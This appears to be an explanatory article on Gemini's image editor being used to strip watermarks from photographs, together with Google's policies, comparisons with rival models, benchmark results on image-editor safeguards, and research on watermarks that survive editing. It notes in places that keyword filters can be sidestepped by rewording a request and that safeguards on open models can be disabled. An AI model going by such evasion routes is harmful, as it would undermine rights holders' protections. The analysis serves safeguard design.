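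## Google's response and the safeguards on image editors

Google responded to the March 2025 reports by saying that using its AI tools to infringe copyright violates its terms of service. Its statement to TechCrunch, public by 17 March, added only one sentence, which Sherrer also quotes: "As with all experimental releases, we're monitoring closely and listening for developer feedback." Google did not say whether it had meant the model to refuse requests to remove watermarks, or whether it would change anything.

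### The rules for users

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last revised on 17 December 2024 and in force at the time, forbids generating or distributing content that violates others' intellectual property rights, bypassing safety filters, and passing off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive. It does not mention watermarks. Someone who removes an agency's watermark and publishes the picture without a licence breaks the policy, but photographers can remove watermarks from their own pictures without breaking it. It is less clear whether the policy forbids a user from removing the watermark from a preview image and keeping the result private.

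According to a help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and Google notifies people whose violations it confirms. It can restrict repeat violators' use of its AI products or of their whole Google account, and they can appeal the restrictions. The page's examples of misuse include fraud, sexual images made without consent and attempts to defeat safety protections. They don't include copyright infringement, but the list is only illustrative. A user who wants to remove one watermark will usually have the clean image before a reviewer sees anything.

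AI Studio and the API also have their own terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March 2026, makes users responsible for what they do with generated content and mentions safety features that block content violating the policy. Human reviewers may read what people submit to the free service, but only after Google has disconnected it from their accounts, so a reviewer could discover watermark removal without learning who did it. The 2025 terms may have differed on any of these points.

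### Did Google block the requests?

On the morning of 17 March, a user on X wrote that Gemini had just refused their request to remove a watermark. Android Central suggested that Google might have noticed the trend and disabled such requests. The site asked Google about it and promised to update its article, but the article includes no reply from Google.

One refusal is weak evidence that the model's behavior changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had refused one removal request in five at random since its release. With so many people trying it, a few complaints about refusals would be unsurprising. Ten refusals in a row on pictures the model had cleaned the day before would be much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce them about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). None of the writers who tested the model in March describes such a comparison.

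Some evidence also points against a complete block. Rocky, writing on 18 March, got back a new picture with the watermark still on it, which was a failed removal rather than a refusal. He may have made the attempt a day or two earlier, however. All of this is consistent with a filter that caught only some wordings, or with no change at all.

Gizmodo predicted that Google would "almost certainly" try to rein in watermark removal, but the next release gave no sign of it. On 7 May 2025 Google moved image generation from an experimental version to a preview with prices and higher usage limits. Kampf did not say which filters accounted for the lower block rates. Google may have fixed false alarms, decided to permit more, or both. It could also have added a filter for watermark requests, since one narrow filter would hardly affect the overall rate. But Kampf's post shows that Google thought developers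 wanted fewer blocked requests and the ability to change one part of a picture "without changing anything else", which is also what a clean watermark removal requires.

Google can act quickly when it decides a feature is a mistake. In August 2026, it withdrew a Google Earth feature one day after rollout that let users alter satellite images with its Nano Banana 2 image model (Hong, 2026, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*). By contrast, Google kept Gemini 2.0 Flash's image editing available after the watermark reports and then expanded it.

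### The comparison with Claude and GPT-4o

Several writers in March contrasted Google's model with more cautious rivals. Sherrer named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o as models that did not allow watermark removal. As a comparison of safeguards, this was close to meaningless because neither model could have done what Gemini was doing. Claude could view uploaded pictures but not produce them, and GPT-4o's native image generation was not yet public. OpenAI had announced that feature in May 2024 but took more than ten months to release it. Google released Gemini's image generation first, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* the day OpenAI's version came out.

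The refusals are still some evidence of what the two companies wanted their models to do. But a company gives up nothing by refusing a request its model can't carry out anyway, so its caution is easier to judge once customers might miss the feature.

OpenAI released its new GPT-4o image generator on 25 March, about a week after the Gemini stories. It could transform an existing picture, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes checks on both the typed request and the finished picture, which block material including child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes. It does not mention watermark removal. Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) reported that the tool had "fewer guardrails than its predecessors". These sources do not establish whether the new GPT-4o would remove the watermark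 from a Getty preview, so the contrast that Sherrer drew on 18 March may have been out of date a week later.

### Where a safeguard can act

OpenAI's later documents show how a company can combine several safeguards. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and prohibited) that check a request before it reaches the image model, and a second system that checks the uploaded pictures and the finished one. According to *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the second system is a multimodal model, which takes in text and pictures together, and OpenAI trained it to consider the user's intent. Together with the account terms, these checks give a company four places to act against watermark removal.

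The terms don't get in the way of someone cleaning their own picture, but they also do nothing about people whom nobody notices.

A filter on the wording of requests is easy to add and would catch anyone who typed "remove the watermark", but it would miss "clean up this photo" or "delete the grey letters". It would also block a photographer who has lost the original file, or an archivist working on an out-of-copyright picture.

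A filter could check uploaded images for the agencies' logos, whatever the user typed. This should be feasible, since Dekel and colleagues' software learned an agency's mark from a few hundred previews. An unknown photographer's signature would be much harder to recognise. Rejecting every watermarked upload would block ordinary uses of trial copies, such as a designer brightening one for a mock-up with the watermark still in place.

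Checking only the output is almost useless here. Violence or nudity is visible in the finished picture, but a photo of a deer with its watermark removed looks like one that never had a watermark. The check would have to compare the output with the upload and block the result if a known mark had disappeared. This would catch removals however the request was worded and still allow the designer's request. It would miss marks the software failed to recognise in the upload, and blocking a picture would waste the computation used to make it.

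No safeguard, at any stage, can verify who owns a photograph, and anyone can type "this is my own picture". This is less of a problem for agency logos, because agencies such as Getty and Shutterstock give paying customers copies without the watermark. Few people therefore have a good reason to remove one, and a company could block those removals without affecting many legitimate users. Removal of personal signatures is harder to block without affecting legitimate users, because photographers themselves are among the people most likely to upload signed pictures.

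Extra layers also block more legitimate requests. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4o, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With only the filters on prompts and outputs, the system produced prohibited output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused permitted requests in 5.9%. Adding refusals by the chat model reduced the first figure to 2.9% but raised the second to 14.4%. These conversations were adversarial, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer of both errors, but the increase in wrongful refusals shows why a company might advertise fewer blocks. In the developer-forum thread *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, users complained that Google's filter rejected ordinary pictures of sleepwear.

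### What tests of current editors cover

In its public description of its newer models, Google does not say how they handle requests to remove watermarks. For Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind lists filtering of the training data, adversarial testing, evaluations of child safety and representation, and SynthID. Most independent tests have not examined watermark removal either. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measures whether models draw famous characters, commercial logos and celebrities from a text prompt, but does not test whether they edit watermarked photographs.

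Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, come closest with EditSafetyBench, a set of test cases for image editors. They took 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe, from 11 categories such as violence, hate and political content. They paired each picture with the same nine instructions:

- three neutral ones, such as improving the image quality
- three that reduce risk, such as blurring sensitive details
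- three with harmful intent, such as adding unsafe elements

This gave 5,940 pairs, which they ran on four systems. The instructions were the same for safe and unsafe pictures, so any difference in the results had to come from the pictures.

| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral instructions on unsafe pictures blocked | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
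| GPT Image 1 Mini | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen through Alibaba's API | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen on the researchers' own hardware | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT responded mainly to the wording of the instruction. When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another 33% of the time, even though an automated moderation tool had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular keywords triggered the refusals.

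EditSafetyBench does not test watermark removal. Copyright is not one of its 11 categories, and none of its instructions is to remove a mark. The closest is a request to blur "identifying visual details", which it counts as benign even though a photographer's name might be such a detail. It also records only whether a system returned an edited picture, so an attempt like Rocky's, which left the watermark in place, would count as allowed.

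Still, the results suggest that a watermark safeguard would be weak if it judged mostly by words. It might refuse "remove the watermark" but accept "improve the image quality" for the same Getty preview, and the editor might then remove the logo as if it were a blemish. Better visual checks are possible. Across all instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to the safe pictures in the sexual category but only 24.4% of edits to the unsafe ones, probably because developers have had years to build nudity detectors. Agency logos vary far less than nudity does, so a detector for them should be easier to build.

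Gizmodo argued in March 2025 that stopping watermark removal completely is probably impossible, because people can disable the safeguards on open models, whose files anyone can download and run. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the open Qwen model accepted all 5,940 requests with its default settings, at an estimated cost of about 1.4 cents per picture. The limited blocking in Alibaba's version came from the service around the model. Gizmodo noted that licence agreements and courts still apply to open models, and that a company protects itself legally by showing that it is trying to prevent misuse. A safeguard on Gemini could still make removal less convenient for people who won't look for another tool, and they may be the majority.

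### Watermarks that resist editing

Photographers and agencies can also change the watermark. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Invisibility*, designed a method called HARVIM that puts a visible mark where software will find the picture hardest to reconstruct. It chooses the watermark m that makes this sum as small as possible:

s(x*(m), x) + R(m)

Here x is the original photograph, and x*(m) is the best reconstruction a generative model can make if it treats every covered pixel as missing. The similarity between the two is s, so a low value means a poor reconstruction. R is a penalty that grows with the size of the mark, because a mark over the whole picture would be very secure but would hide the picture from buyers. A small additional model keeps the mark readable as a name or logo.

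In a portrait taken against a plain wall, a model can fill the gap almost perfectly if the mark covers only the wall, so s is high, but if the mark covers the eyes, the model has to invent them and s drops. HARVIM would therefore move the mark onto the face. Finding the best position would take far too much computation, so the software alternates between improving the reconstruction by a few steps and adjusting the mark to make it worse. Liu and colleagues guided the process with a fairly simple model trained on celebrity portraits, and found that the marks also resisted more advanced removal tools.

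HARVIM would make a copy produced by an editor like Gemini less faithful without necessarily making it look worse. That helps mainly when the thief needs a particular person's face rather than any pleasant portrait. The mark would also cover the part of the picture an honest buyer most wants to see. HARVIM's calculation also treats covered pixels as lost, but the semi-transparent marks agencies favour let much of the photograph show through.

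An invisible watermark leaves the preview clear. It doesn't prevent copying, but it can help an owner recognise a copy later. However, editing often destroys it. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SleeperMark, an invisible watermark, on photographs of churches. They could still detect it in 99.9% of pictures after edits with DiffusionCLIP, an older editor, but in only 33.9% after edits with the newer FLUX.1 Kontext. Retraining the detector on up to 3,200 edited pictures did not recover the watermarks.

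They explain why with a result from information theory. If a watermark carries B random bits and only I bits of information about it survive the edit, the chance that a detector gets at least part of the message wrong is no lower than

1 − (I + 1) / B

If 40 bits of information from a 100-bit watermark survive, the limit is 1 − 41/100 = 59%. No detector can do better, because the rest of the information is no longer in the picture.

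Wu and colleagues retrained an image editor to preserve watermarks, using a method they call SafeMark. During training, a decoder reads the watermark in each edited picture, and the editor is penalised for every bit the decoder gets wrong and for departing from the original editor's output. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the changes apply only in the last 6 of 28 steps, when the layout is settled and the editor is refining details. Detection rates for three kinds of watermark rose from 16–75% to 97.8–100%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures.

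If Google trained Gemini this way, a user could still erase a visible Getty logo, but an invisible mark that Getty had put in the preview might survive and identify the source. Only Google can retrain Gemini, so it would have to cooperate and agree with the agencies on which watermarks to preserve. The change would not affect people running an ordinary open model at home.

### Google's own marks since 2025

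Google has since made its own visible mark optional. When it released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, it dropped the Gemini mark for AI Ultra subscribers and developers using AI Studio, according to Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026). People had used AI Studio to remove watermarks in March 2025, so after the change, a similar edit there would have had no visible Gemini mark.

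Google let everyone else turn off visible watermarks on 14 August 2026, as *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that day. The setting, called Media Watermark, covers images, videos and music, and is unavailable in some countries, including China. Google's Josh Woodward, quoted by TechRadar, called the change a fix for a "papercut" and a balance between "creative control and safety".

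Google kept both SynthID and the C2PA metadata that it had begun adding to Nano Banana Pro's pictures in November 2025, as Kohli and Richardson announced. Gizchina argued that losing the old logo mattered little, because anyone could already crop it out. That is true for people who set out to deceive, but other users would often have left the logo in place, where viewers could see it without running a check.
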